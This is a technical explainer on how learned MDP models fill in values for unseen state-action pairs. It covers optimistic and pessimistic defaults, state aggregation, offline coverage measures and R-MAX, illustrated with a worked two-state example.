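# Default values for unseen state-action pairs in learned abstract models used for planning

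## What a planner does with actions it has no data on

In reinforcement learning and operations research, planning means choosing actions by computing their consequences in a model of the problem. The true model is rarely available, so engineers learn one from logs of what happened when a person or program acted. They estimate how often each action led to each situation and what reward it produced, then plan with those estimates.

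A planner that compares all the available actions needs a number for each one, including any that were never tried in that situation. The number used in place of the missing data is called the default value, or fallback value. It may be chosen deliberately and supported by a theorem, or it may be whatever the array held before any data was recorded. In both cases it can determine the plan, because a high default steers the planner toward untried actions and a low one keeps it among actions in the data.

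### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action. A state-action pair is one action in one state. A model stores a reward and a next-state distribution for each pair, so it can have data on one action in a state and none on another.

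A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies, planners add up the rewards each one collects, multiplying every further step's reward by a discount factor γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 a step later and 0.81 the step after that, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The Q-value of a pair is the expected discounted total from taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

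Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the average, over next states s′, of the largest Q(s′, a′)

A Bellman backup computes the right-hand side from the current table of Q-values and writes the result into the table. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state that repeated backups work because each sweep over all the pairs shrinks the largest error in the table by at least the factor γ. The effect of the starting values therefore fades with repeated sweeps, but only for pairs that have a row in the model to back up from.

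A problem with two states, S and T, shows what a default does. The discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 2.

- In S, "stay" earns 1 and remains in S.
- In S, "go" earns 0 and leads to T.
- In T, "back" earns 0 and returns to S.
- In T, "try" has no data.

If the planner uses only the three known pairs, its best plan is to stay in S forever, which has a value of 10. T has a value of 9, because "back" gives no reward and delays the 10 by one step. The true value of "try" could be anywhere from 0 (a trap that never gives a reward) to 20 (the maximum reward of 2 at every step).

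### Zero divided by zero

The simplest way to learn a model is to count. For problems small enough to fit in a table, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes keeping a counter for every combination of state, action and next state, and a running sum of rewards for every state-action pair. The estimated probability of a next state is its count divided by the number of times the pair occurred, and the estimated reward is the sum divided by the same number. These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the ones under which the recorded data are most probable.

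For "try", both estimates are zero divided by zero. Maximum likelihood can't settle on a value, since every possible distribution fits an empty record equally well. A program will either crash or contain a line that prevents the crash, and that line sets a default, whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose the programmer fills both tables with zeros and skips the division when the count is zero. The reward of "try" and all its transition probabilities are then 0. These zeros don't form a probability distribution, but the Bellman backup still runs and returns 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the planner treats an untested action as worthless. A planner that skips "try" during its backups also has a default, because the entry keeps its starting value.

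Published work does not always specify the default it uses. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compares its method against a frequency table learned from 10 demonstration episodes. All four parts of the table (starting states, transitions, rewards and observations) handle unseen conditions with what the paper calls "a silent default". With so few episodes, many conditions must be unseen, so the default probably determines much of that baseline's behavior. The paper describes the table as weak when samples are scarce, and reports a rerun with 1,000 episodes on four harder environments to show the effect of more data.

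*Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) studies how to estimate the average measurement in each state. If a state has not been visited, its estimate is set to "an arbitrary default value". This adds a term to the expected error equal to the squared gap between the default and the true average, times the probability that the state is still unvisited.

The paper also mentions two alternatives, which are to visit every state once before starting or to give each state one fictitious observation at a fixed value. The fictitious observation introduces a small bias that soon fades. In the two-state problem, it lasts longer than a plain default, which would disappear after the first real trial. Suppose "try" starts with one fictitious reward of 2 and a loop back to T, and its real reward is 0. After one real trial the average reward is 1, which is still high enough that the planner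 in T tries again. After two it is 0.67, and the planner goes back to S.

The number of unseen pairs depends on how the data were collected. With a simulator that can start from any pair, as Chi and colleagues describe, one can sample every pair equally often and leave none unseen. In online learning, the agent learns while acting. It reaches only the states its own actions lead to, but it can test an untried action and replace the default with an estimate from data. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, so the model keeps its default for any pair the dataset lacks. Chi and colleagues add that full coverage is often unrealistic offline and also unnecessary, since the data need to contain only the pairs that a good policy would visit. In the two-state problem, a dataset without "try" is adequate if staying in S is best, but one cannot tell from the data whether it is.

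The states themselves may also be learned. Many planners work on an abstract model, in which a group of original states counts as one abstract state. *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (2018) trains a neural network to map a stream of observations to discrete states, then builds its transition and reward table by counting moves between them. The system already contained a second network that predicted transitions, but the paper prefers the table because that network learns slowly and the agent should be able to use new transitions immediately. The table also makes missing data easier to spot, because the rows for unseen pairs are empty. The network would return a prediction for those pairs as well, and that prediction is also a default. In the two-state problem, T could well be a group of this kind, with "try" untested in every one of its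 members.

### When the default changes the plan

Let d be the default Q-value of "try". In T, the planner compares d with the value of "back", which is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and picks "try" when d exceeds 9. In S, it must first take "go", which gives no reward, so going to T to try is worth 0.9 × d. Staying is worth 10, so the planner leaves S when d exceeds 10/0.9, or about 11.11.

When d is between the two thresholds, the plan is easy to misjudge. With d = 10, the planner never leaves S on purpose, so a test run from S looks cautious. But if a slip or an outside disturbance puts the system in T, the planner picks the untested action.

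Above 11.11, the default also affects pairs that have plenty of data. Even if the data contain a thousand trials of "go", all with the same result, its Q-value is still 0.9 × d, which depends entirely on the guess for "try". In any model, backups pass defaults to earlier states in this way, but the defaults shrink by a tenth per step at this discount factor, which limits their reach. If k steps without reward separate S from an unseen pair, the planner heads for that pair only when 0.9 to the power k, times d, exceeds 10. With the largest possible default, 20, k can be at most six.

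For a general discount factor γ, the thresholds are γ/(1 − γ) in T and 1/(γ(1 − γ)) in S. At γ = 0.99 they are 99 and 101.01, so a default of 20, the most optimistic value available at γ = 0.9, is far below both. Changing the discount factor without adjusting the default therefore changes how optimistic the default is.

### The forms a default can take

Besides a Q-value, a default can be a made-up reward, a made-up next state, or the removal of the action. The table gives the value of "try" under each form, with an immediate reward of 0 unless the row lists a different one.

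| What the model contains for "try" | Value of "try" | Choice in T |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (action deleted) | none; T is worth 9 | back |
| Move to an absorbing state paying 0 | 0 | back |
| Loop back to T, reward 0 | 8.1 | back |
| Move to an absorbing state, mean known reward (0.33) throughout | 3.33 | back |
| Loop back to T, mean known reward | 8.43 | back |
| Next state S or T with equal probability | 8.55 | back |
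| Unknown next state worth 0.75 of staying in T | 6.08 | back |
| Loop at the maximum reward (2) | 20 | try |

**Deletion.** Deleting "try" leaves T with one action and a value of 9, so the planner behaves as it would with any default below 9. Deletion fails in a state where every action is unseen, because the planner has no actions to maximise over. Such states are common because a recorded run can end in a state never visited before, leaving no data on any action from there. A second default must cover that case.

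The word "self-loop" covers two different models, whose values differ widely when the made-up reward is low. In one, "try" leads to an absorbing state, which the planner can never leave. The made-up reward then repeats forever, so "try" is worth 0 if that reward is zero and 3.33 if it is the mean of the three known rewards (1, 0 and 0). In the other model, "try" leads back to T, where "back" is still available. The planner loses one step and then returns to S, so a zero-reward loop is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. At the maximum reward of 2 per step, both models give a value of 20, because the planner does best by staying in the loop.

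*On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses loops back to the same state. Its rule applies to states from which the data contain no transitions at all, and it assumes that the rewards are known. A loop then repeats the known reward indefinitely. If "try" had a known reward and an unknown destination, the loop would make it worth choosing in T at a reward of 0.9 or more, and worth leaving S for at a reward above 1.11.

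The R-MAX algorithm uses the maximum-reward loop as its default to make an agent explore. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) applies R-MAX to a discretised problem, in which each cell of a grid stands for many original states, and extends the default to every pair with fewer than m recorded visits. In practice, "unseen" often includes pairs that have been visited, but fewer times than a threshold like m.

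A default equal to the mean reward is less neutral than it looks, because it depends on what is averaged. The mean over the three known pairs is 0.33. If the records hold 100 transitions, 98 of them "stay" and one each of "go" and "back", the mean over transitions is 0.98. The absorbing state is then worth 9.8, and the planner in T picks "try". The model of the known pairs is the same in both cases.

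Chi and colleagues give an unseen pair a uniform transition row, in which every next state is equally likely. With a reward of zero, "try" is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9) = 8.55, only slightly less than "back". But they take the rewards as known, and with a known reward of 2 the same row would make "try" worth 13.79, enough for the planner to leave state S. The uniform row has no effect in their own offline algorithm, which subtracts a penalty that grows as data get scarcer and replaces any negative result with zero. For a pair with no data, the penalty reaches its cap, which is at least as large as any value the pair could have, so the pair's value is 0 whatever the row contains.

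*Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007) describes an older method for symbolic models, which represent actions as logical rules. The paper applies it to a simulated gripper that stacks blocks. The learned rules group outcomes too rare or too messy to model, such as the many ways a tall stack can topple, as "noise" with a probability but no next state. The planner searched a sampled tree four steps deep and estimated the value of the missing state by multiplying the value of staying in the present state by 0.75.

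For "try", this gives 0.9 × 0.75 × 9 = 6.08. The paper calls the scaling "only a guess" and explains that no constant could be right, because a collapsed tower is bad when the goal is a tall stack and good when the goal is to have all the blocks on the table. The paper expresses the hope that later methods would learn values for noise outcomes. In the same system, a default rule that mixes "no change" with noise covers any pair that no specific rule covers. One of the paper's illustrations gives the two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which would make "try" worth 7.29.

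Any default value Q for an unseen state-action pair can be built into the model with an absorbing state. The pair leads to that state with certainty, and the model gives a reward of Q × (1 − γ) on the way in and at every step after, where γ is the discount factor. The total is Q(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals Q. For example, with γ = 0.9, a default of 12 for "try" becomes a state with a reward of 1.2 per step, and a single backup confirms the value, since 1.2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12. Zehfroosh and Tanner (2020), in *A Hybrid PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use this construction in a proof about how quickly their algorithm learns. Each pair not yet classed as known gets its own absorbing state, with a reward based on the algorithm's current estimate for that pair. The estimate starts at the largest possible value and comes down as data arrive.

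The conversion lets standard planning software accept the model as an ordinary MDP, with no special case for missing data. It also makes defaults easier to judge. Few people can tell whether a value of 11.11 is high, but most can say whether an untested action is likely to yield a reward of more than 1.11 per step, forever, when the best known action yields 1.

### Zero is low for rewards and high for costs

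Many planning problems minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. Let every cost in the two-state problem be 2 minus the reward, so "stay" costs 1, while "go" and "back" cost 2. The policies rank the same as before, and every total cost is 20 minus the old value. Staying in S costs 10 in total. From T, "back" costs 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The planner in T picks "try" when its default cost is below 11, and the planner in S picks "go" to reach "try" when that default cost is below 8.89.

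Filling the empty row with zeros has the opposite effect when the problem uses costs instead of rewards. Zero was the worst value "try" could have with rewards, so the planner avoided it, but it is the best value with costs. Leaving S in order to try costs 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, while staying costs 10, so the planner chooses the untested action. Zero is therefore a pessimistic default (at or below the value the pair could really have) with rewards and an optimistic default (at or above that value) with costs. Subtracting 1 from every reward puts zero somewhere between the worst and best possible values.

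| How the problem is written | Picks "try" in T when the default is | Leaves S when the default is | Plan with a default of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from 0 to 2 | above 9 | above 11.11 | stay; from T, back |
| Rewards from −1 to 1 | above −1 | above 1.11 | stay; from T, try |
| Costs from 0 to 2 | below 11 | below 8.89 | go, then try |

The fraction rule has the same weakness. Multiplying by three quarters makes a positive value worse, as Pasula and colleagues intended, but it improves a negative one by shrinking the cost. With an immediate cost of 2 for "try", their factor reduces the total cost of being in T to 6.15, and the planner leaves S.

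Computing the default from the size of the rewards can guard against a change of sign. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) does this in an offline comparison on datasets of 8 to 2,048 random transitions. With 8 transitions, at most 8 pairs have any data, so defaults fill nearly the whole table. The pessimistic method in the comparison assigns every unseen pair the value −r/(1 − γ), where r is the scale of the rewards observed so far. If r is the largest observed reward, which is 1 here, and γ = 0.9, "try" gets −1/0.1 = −10.

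A default of −10 is lower than the true value of "try" could be, because no reward in the problem is negative. In T this doesn't affect the choice, since 0 and −10 are both less than 9. It does matter for known actions that might lead to unseen pairs. If an action has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a state where no action has data, a default of −10 instead of 0 lowers its value by 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, which can be enough to change the planner's choice. The default can also be too high, because its scale comes from the data and an untried action may do more damage than anything recorded.

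The same comparison distinguishes states where a recorded run really ended from states that the data happen never to leave. Neither kind has outgoing transitions in a table of counts. The method assigns a future value of 0 after a true ending and uses the floor only for unseen pairs. If it used the floor for both, the planner would treat every finished episode as a catastrophe.

### What a wrong default costs

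With rewards again, the two extreme cases starting from S give losses of 10 and 8. If "try" really earns 0 forever with no way back, a planner with an optimistic default goes to T, tries, and collects 0 instead of 10. If "try" really earns 2 forever, a planner with a pessimistic default stays in S and collects 10 instead of 0.9 × 20 = 18.

If these were the only possibilities and the planner could choose only once, leaving S would be the better choice when the probability of the good case exceeds 10/18, or about 56 percent. This matches the earlier threshold, since 10/18 of 20 is 11.11. A default can therefore be read as an estimate of that probability, with 0 implying that the good case is impossible and 20 that it is certain. People who choose an extreme default usually do so because they care more about one of the two losses or expect to be able to correct one of them, rather than because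 they are certain.

An online learner can correct an optimistic default by trying the action, but an offline planner cannot. Suppose "try" earns 0 and leaves the system in T, with "back" still available. An online learner with an optimistic default goes to T, tries once, records the zero, returns to S and stays there. It collects 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, a loss of 2.71. An offline planner with the same default can't record the result, so its policy keeps choosing "try" and collects 0. Neither corrects a pessimistic default, because neither takes the action that would prove it wrong. If "try" is a trap, the online learner also loses the full 10, even though it records the correct value.

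Giving each unseen pair a best guess instead of an extreme value can still lead the planner to choose badly, even if the guesses are right on average, because the planner acts on the highest guess. Suppose T has five untried actions, each really worth 5, and the model's estimate for each is off by 8, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Each estimate is then either 13 or −3, and the estimates have no bias. The chance that at least one of the five is 13 is 31/32, or 97 percent. When that happens, the planner in T prefers that action to "back", and the planner in S goes to T to take it, since 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 is more than 10. The trip is really worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The estimates that are too low don't offset this loss, because the planner doesn't choose those actions.

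Researchers call this model exploitation, meaning that the planner chooses actions because the model overrates them. Having more untried actions makes the problem worse, because each is another chance of a large overestimate. A more thorough search also makes it worse. State-action pairs with many records have small errors, so the planner seldom chooses them by mistake. An online learner discovers the error when it tries the action, but offline the overrated action stays in the plan, and the planner's forecast of 11.7 doesn't reveal it.

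Using a single constant for all unseen pairs removes the random differences between guesses, but the constant still has to be chosen. The known pairs are a doubtful guide to the unknown ones, because data are often missing for a reason. For example, an operator may have avoided the action "try" because it damages the machine, or may never have got round to it, and the row is empty in both cases.

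## How grouping states hides and creates missing data

An abstract model's table has one row for each action in each group of states, and a record from any state in the group fills that row. The row can therefore be filled even if the action was never tried in some of those states, whereas a table of the original states would show each gap as an empty row. Whether a pair counts as unseen thus depends on the grouping as well as on the data.

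### Pooled records can cover a gap

Suppose T is a group of two original states, x and y, and "go" leads to each with equal probability. An operator has taken "try" 100 times in x, each time earning 1.5 and staying in x. The operator has never taken "try" in y because it would wreck the machine, which would then earn 0 forever.

The abstract model has 100 records of "try" in T, all with a reward of 1.5 and a return to T. It gives "try" a value of 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15 and "go" a value of 13.5, so the planner leaves S, where staying is worth 10. But half of the trips end in y, so the plan is really worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0) = 6.75. Even the most pessimistic default would not change the plan, because the model has no state-action pair without records.

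If the model keeps x and y apart, "try" in y is unseen, and a default of 0 makes the planner take "back" there. It then plans to go to T, try in x and turn back from y. The value V of this plan satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V), which gives 11.34, more than the value of staying in S. Adding one trial in y to the grouped model would help much less. The average reward would fall from 1.5 to 1.49 and one record in 101 would lead to the wrecked machine, but "try" would still look worth about 13.6, so the planner would still leave S.

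Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe where a group's data came from with a weighting function, ω(s, a). It gives the share of the group's records for action a that came from original state s, so the weights for each action add up to 1 within a group. As the number of records grows, the counts approach a weighted average of the original states:

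abstract reward of a = the sum, over the states s in the group, of ω(s, a) × R(s, a)

The transition probabilities are averages with the same weights. In T, the weights for "try" are 1 for x and 0 for y, while for "back" they might be a half each. A weight of zero means that the group hides missing data for that action in that original state. If the logs contain the original states, an engineer can compute the weights and list the zeros before planning. In the setting that Starre and colleagues analyse, the agent can't do this because it observes only the group.

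### Finer groups leave more rows empty

Splitting the groups reveals missing data that grouping hid, but it also spreads the same records over more state-action pairs. The table below assumes 1,000 transitions and five actions, with each transition equally likely to fall on any pair. The chance that a given pair has no data is (1 − 1/number of pairs) to the power 1,000.

| Groups | Pairs | Records per pair | Pairs with no record | Pairs with fewer than 10 records |
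|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 20 | almost none | about 0.5% |
| 100 | 500 | 2 | 13.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 82% | practically all |

With 1,000 groups, the default supplies about 4,100 of the 5,000 rows, so the choice of default matters more than the data. With 100 groups, the share of rows it fills depends on how many records a state-action pair needs to count as seen. The default fills about one row in seven if one record is enough, but nearly all of them if the rule requires ten. Real logs usually leave more rows empty than this, because operators repeat the actions they prefer.

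### How alike the grouped states must be

A hidden gap does little harm if the states in a group really behave alike. Starre and colleagues use a condition called approximate model similarity. Two original states may share a group only if, for every action, their rewards differ by at most η_R and their probabilities of moving to any given group differ by at most η_T. When both limits equal η, the policy that is best in the abstract model has a bounded loss in the real problem. The paper takes this bound from earlier work:

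loss ≤ 2η × (1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)², where n is the number of groups

Under this condition, the bound holds for any weighting function, so it applies whichever members of the group the records came from. But it is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10, so a bound above 10 guarantees nothing. For ten groups, η = 0.001 limits the loss to 1.82, but η = 0.01 gives a bound of 18.2. For 1,000 groups, a bound of 1.82 requires η to be about 0.00001. The bound grows with the number of groups because η_T limits the difference for each next group separately, and many small differences can add up.

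A more basic difficulty is that the condition covers every action in every original state, including state-action pairs with no data. Records of "try" in x can't show whether "try" does the same in y, so someone has to know that from the physics of the machine or assume it.

### Samples through a group are not independent

Some rules treat a state-action pair as known after m visits. The value of m usually comes from a derivation that assumes independent samples, like repeated tosses of one coin. Starre and colleagues show with a small example that grouping states can break this assumption when an agent collects the data while acting.

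The example has four original states and one action. States 1 and 2 form group A, state 3 is group B and state 4 is group C. From state 1 the process moves to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2 the probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C always leads back to state 2.

If the process starts in state 1, the first recorded move out of A goes to B with probability 0.6, and the second does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two samples were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 (the paper prints 0.321, apparently a slip). The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to B brings the process back to state 1, where B is again the likelier destination. The second sample depends on the first through the current state, which the agent can't see because both states look like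 A.

The paper fixes the rule with a theorem about martingales, which requires only that each sample's error have an expected value of zero given everything that came before. The bound on the chance of a bad estimate shrinks as exp(−Nε²/2) for independent samples but only as exp(−Nε²/8) for samples through a group, where N is the number of samples and ε is the allowed total error in the next-state probabilities. The required number of samples, m, therefore has to be about four times as large. With ten groups, an ε of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, m for a single pair rises from 1,986 to 7,942. With the larger m, Starre and colleagues extend R-MAX's guarantee to grouped states, with an added loss that grows with η.

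Grouping states also weakens what it means for a pair to be "known". The theorem shows that the estimate is close to an average over the original states visited so far, weighted by how often each was visited. If the probabilities in the example were 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.6 and 0.4, the first 20 moves out of A, starting in state 1, would all go to B with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. A rule with m = 20 would then declare the pair known and record that A always leads to B, although in state 2 this happens only 1 percent of the time. The estimate is accurate for state 1, which supplied every sample, and if the algorithm stops recording at m, as many do, it is never corrected for state 2. Only the similarity condition rules this out, since a small η_T would not allow states 1 and 2 in the same group.

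### Coverage after pooling

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning measure missing data by coverage. One common measure, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio of any state-action pair's share of a policy's visits to its share of the data. A pair with 10 percent of the visits and 1 percent of the data has a ratio of 10. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite.

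Adding up the shares within each group makes coverage look better. Suppose a policy takes an action 5 percent of the time in x and 5 percent in y, and the data have 10 percent of their records in x and none in y. The ratio for y is infinite, but the ratio for the group is 10/10 = 1, which hides the missing data in y.

A different measure governs pooled data, which Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) call aggregated concentrability in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It compares how often the policy visits each group in the abstract model, where transitions are weighted by the data, with that group's share of the data. Visit counts in the abstract model can differ greatly from those in the real problem, because the policy may end up in different places in each.

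Their example runs for H steps, and each step has its own copies of three states, p, q and r. States p and q form a group, and r stands alone. The policy under evaluation always takes an action that leads from p to q, from q to r, and from r back to r, so by the third step it has left the group permanently. The data come from a policy that nearly always takes the other action. Under that action, about half of the runs still in the group leave it at each step, and p stays far more common than q among the runs that remain.

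The few records of the evaluated action in the group therefore come mostly from p, where the action leads to q, which is in the same group. In the abstract model, the policy stays in the group with probability at least (H − 1)/(H + 2) at each step. With H = 20, that is 86 percent per step, and the policy is in the group at step 20 with probability at least 2.6 percent. At most one run in a million in the data is in the group at that step, and in the real environment the policy never is. Ordinary concentrability grows no faster than H³ in this example, while the aggregated version grows exponentially with H.

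Grouping states can also make missing data matter when it otherwise wouldn't. With 100,000 recorded runs, the group at step 20 would probably have no records, so the model would need a default there. That default would affect the estimated value of a policy that never reaches the group in reality.

Jia and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method needs a number of samples proportional to aggregated concentrability, which is exponential in H for problems like this one. This holds even if the data records complete runs instead of separate transitions, and even if all the states in a group have the same value under the policy, which might seem to make pooling safe. The theorem assumes that the method has no information to tell grouped states apart, and that there are so many original states that each one rarely appears twice. It concerns evaluating a given policy rather than finding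 a good one, but planners also have to compare policies, so the result is a reason for caution in planning too.

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure is a special case of a more general one. The paper studies value estimates that are weighted sums of features, and a grouping is the case with one feature per group and action. Its coverage measure follows the features through the approximate dynamics implied by the data. For groups, it becomes the average over the data of the squared ratio of visits to data, instead of the largest ratio. A pair with 10 percent of the visits and 1 percent of the data adds 0.1²/0.01 = 1 to this average. With plenty of data, the main term of the error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of coverage to the number of samples, so if coverage increases a hundredfold,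 keeping that term the same takes a hundred times as much data.

The same paper explains when the approximate dynamics can be trusted. The visits in the abstract model match the real ones if a Bellman backup of any table with one value per group and action gives another such table. An exact model-similarity grouping, with η = 0, satisfies this condition. Jia's example doesn't, because the evaluated action keeps p in the group and takes q out of it.

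Grouping can help a lot when similar states have similar values. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric*, consider problems in which the agent sees only partial observations and has to rely on its history. With five possible observations and two actions, there are 10 billion histories of ten steps, and hardly any would appear in a dataset. They group histories that imply nearly the same probabilities for the hidden state. Assuming that the policy and its long-term value change smoothly with those probabilities, coverage of the groups is no worse than coverage of the raw histories, and in some cases it avoids exponential growth with history length. The value of "try" would violate this smoothness assumption, since it drops from 15 to 0 between x and y, which the model treats as one state.

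### A loss that more data and better defaults leave in place

So far the trouble has been too few records in the right places. A coarse grouping can also cause a loss that remains when every row is full. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, a paper mainly about exploration methods, give a worst-case result for any agent that acts through a fixed grouping. Its total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes is at least of the order of

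(a fixed amount per episode × K) + (a learning cost that grows with √K)

Running four times as many episodes doubles the loss from learning but quadruples the loss from grouping, which is a fixed amount per episode that depends on how much the grouped states differ. With H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from grouping per episode is at most Hη_R + H²η_P/2, up to a constant factor. Here η_R is the largest difference in reward within a group, and η_P is the largest total difference in next-group probabilities within a group. With ten steps, η_R = 0.01 and η_P = 0.02, the formula gives 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 before the constant factor, out of a possible 10.

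A one-step problem shows why no default can make up for the reward lost by grouping states. Each episode starts in x or y with equal probability. "Left" earns 1 in x and 0 in y, and "right" does the opposite. An agent that can tell x from y can earn 1 every time, but one that sees only the group averages 0.5 whatever it does, or about 500 less over 1,000 episodes. Kandemir and Çelikok give every unvisited abstract pair an estimated reward of 1, the highest possible, which makes the agent willing to try both actions. After one trial of each, estimates from data have replaced both defaults, and the agent still averages 0.5.

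The problem doesn't show up in the group's own records either. The rewards for "left" look like tosses of a fair coin, and the model correctly predicts their average as 0.5. Kandemir and Çelikok describe a related problem with agents that learn their own grouping. If an agent scores a grouping by how well it predicts the next group, a coarse grouping does very well (a single group containing every state predicts perfectly), and the agent can keep losing reward in every episode. They show that an existing algorithm avoids this by scoring all candidate groupings on how well they predict reward plus the value of the next state. Their proof assumes that one of the candidates is correct.

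### Borrowing from a coarser group

One compromise is to keep two levels of grouping, so that the planner uses the fine group where it has data and the coarse group where it doesn't. If the 1,000 fine groups in the earlier table were subdivisions of the ten coarse ones, an empty fine pair would get an estimate based on about 20 records instead of a constant.

The definition of model similarity gives a bound on the error this brings in. The coarse estimate is an average over states in the coarse group, so apart from sampling error its reward is within η_R of the true one. If each of k next states has a probability that is off by at most η_T, then at most kη_T/2 of the total probability is in the wrong place. Let W be the gap between the best and worst next-state values. The borrowed Q-value is then off by at most

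η_R + γ × (kη_T/2) × W

With η_R = 0.1, γ = 0.9, k = 10, η_T = 0.02 and W = 10, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. Starre and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows arithmetically from their definition. It covers one backup and assumes the next-state values are correct, so any errors in those values are additional.

A borrowed estimate can be too high or too low, so unlike an extreme constant, it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. Subtracting the bound makes it pessimistic, and adding the bound makes it optimistic, provided that η is correct. As before, the difficulty is that the limits must hold for pairs that have no data.

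In the example with x and y, backing off undoes the benefit of the split. "Try" in y has no records, so the planner borrows the estimate for T, which comes entirely from x. That estimate is 15, so the planner chooses "try" in y and wrecks the machine. Backing off works best when gaps are accidental, as in the table with evenly scattered records, and worst when someone left them on purpose. Nearest-neighbour models borrow from the closest recorded pairs instead of a fixed group, but they also depend on whether the neighbours are alike.

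A strict switch between levels also makes estimates jump. Suppose the coarse estimate of a reward is 1, from 20 records, and the first record in the fine group is 0. The estimate falls from 1 to 0 after one observation. Treating the coarse estimate as five fictitious observations gives 5/6, or about 0.83, and the coarse estimate's weight then shrinks gradually as the fine group gains records.

### A finite model of language-model agents

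These choices arise in current work on agents built from language models, whose inputs and outputs are free text. Almost every situation in their logs is unique, so a table without grouping would be empty nearly everywhere. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Digital-Twin MDP", a finite model of how such an agent reasons. The paper's main case is an agent that looks for the cause of failures in IT systems. The training data are 819 runs from 12 failure scenarios, with 12,079 turns in total.

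A language model converts each turn into an abstract state and an abstract action, which is the component the agent examines next. In the simplest grouping, the state lists every component by name, with 2 for a primary failure, 1 for a failure caused by another failure, and 0 for normal. The second grouping uses pairs of name and type. The third drops the names and describes components by their distance in the dependency network from the first symptom and from suspected failures.

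Even the simplest grouping creates far more state-action pairs than this amount of data can cover. With only ten components, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states and 590,490 pairs. Each turn adds a record to one pair, so 12,079 turns could cover at most about 2 percent of them. Many of those states would never occur in practice, but the gaps would still be large. The named groupings also have no entry for a component new to the system, and Yang and colleagues note that policies learned with them do not extend to other sets of components.

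The distance-based grouping can handle new components because it pools all components at the same distances from the suspected failures. But this means that if a database and a cache are at the same distances, records of examining one count for the other. The state codes may also hide which components the agent has not yet examined. There are only three codes, so an unexamined component has to share one with components the agent has assessed, presumably the 0 for normal.

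The selected policy comes from conservative Q-learning, which trains a neural network on the recorded runs and lowers the values of actions missing from the data. The network returns a value for every state-action pair, so its training implicitly sets the default for unseen pairs. The paper doesn't plan on a table of counts, report how many pairs are absent from the traces, or discuss what value they should get.

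The network's score for a component can determine whether the agent examines it. In one of the three ways of using the policy, the system drops any component that scores below a threshold, by default the 85th percentile of the candidates' scores. If the network scores a component too low because no run examined it in a similar situation, the agent skips it, and the next set of logs is missing the same data.

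Yang and colleagues choose among candidate policies partly by estimating their values from held-out logs. Jia's result shows that such estimates can fail under grouping, so their live tests are better evidence. On six test scenarios, with 15 runs each, all three groupings scored higher than the original agent, though the gain from grouping by names alone was not statistically significant. The name-and-type and distance-based groupings differed little, so it is unclear from these tests which is better. When the same policies were applied to software-engineering failures without retraining, the distance-based version did best on average, as one would expect if pooling by position in the network carries over to new cases better than pooling by name.

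## High default values that make the planner explore

An online learner can correct a default that is too high, so programmers had long used optimistic starting values to make agents explore. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) formalized this practice as an algorithm with a proven performance guarantee.

### R-MAX step by step

R-MAX needs two numbers in advance: the maximum reward and a threshold m, the number of times a state-action pair must be tried before its data counts as reliable.

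1. Give every state-action pair the maximum reward and a loop back to the same state. In the two-state problem, every pair is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.
2. Compute the best plan in this model and follow it, recording each reward and next state.
3. When a pair reaches m records, replace its made-up row with the averages from those records, and plan again.

Brafman and Tennenholtz send all unknown pairs to a single fictitious state that gives the maximum reward at every step. Rao and Whiteson (2012) note in *V-MAX* that looping each unknown pair back to its own state with that reward can have the same effect. Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm also maximises average reward instead of discounted reward, and it covers games against an opponent.

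Suppose "try" earns 0 and leaves the system in T, from which "back" still works. With m = 3, the agent starts in S with no data and breaks ties by choosing "stay" in S and "back" in T.

| Steps | What the agent does | Values that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | stay, three times | every pair 20 |
| 4–9 | go and back, three times each | stay 19, unknown pairs 20 |
| 10 | go | stay 17.2, go 18 |
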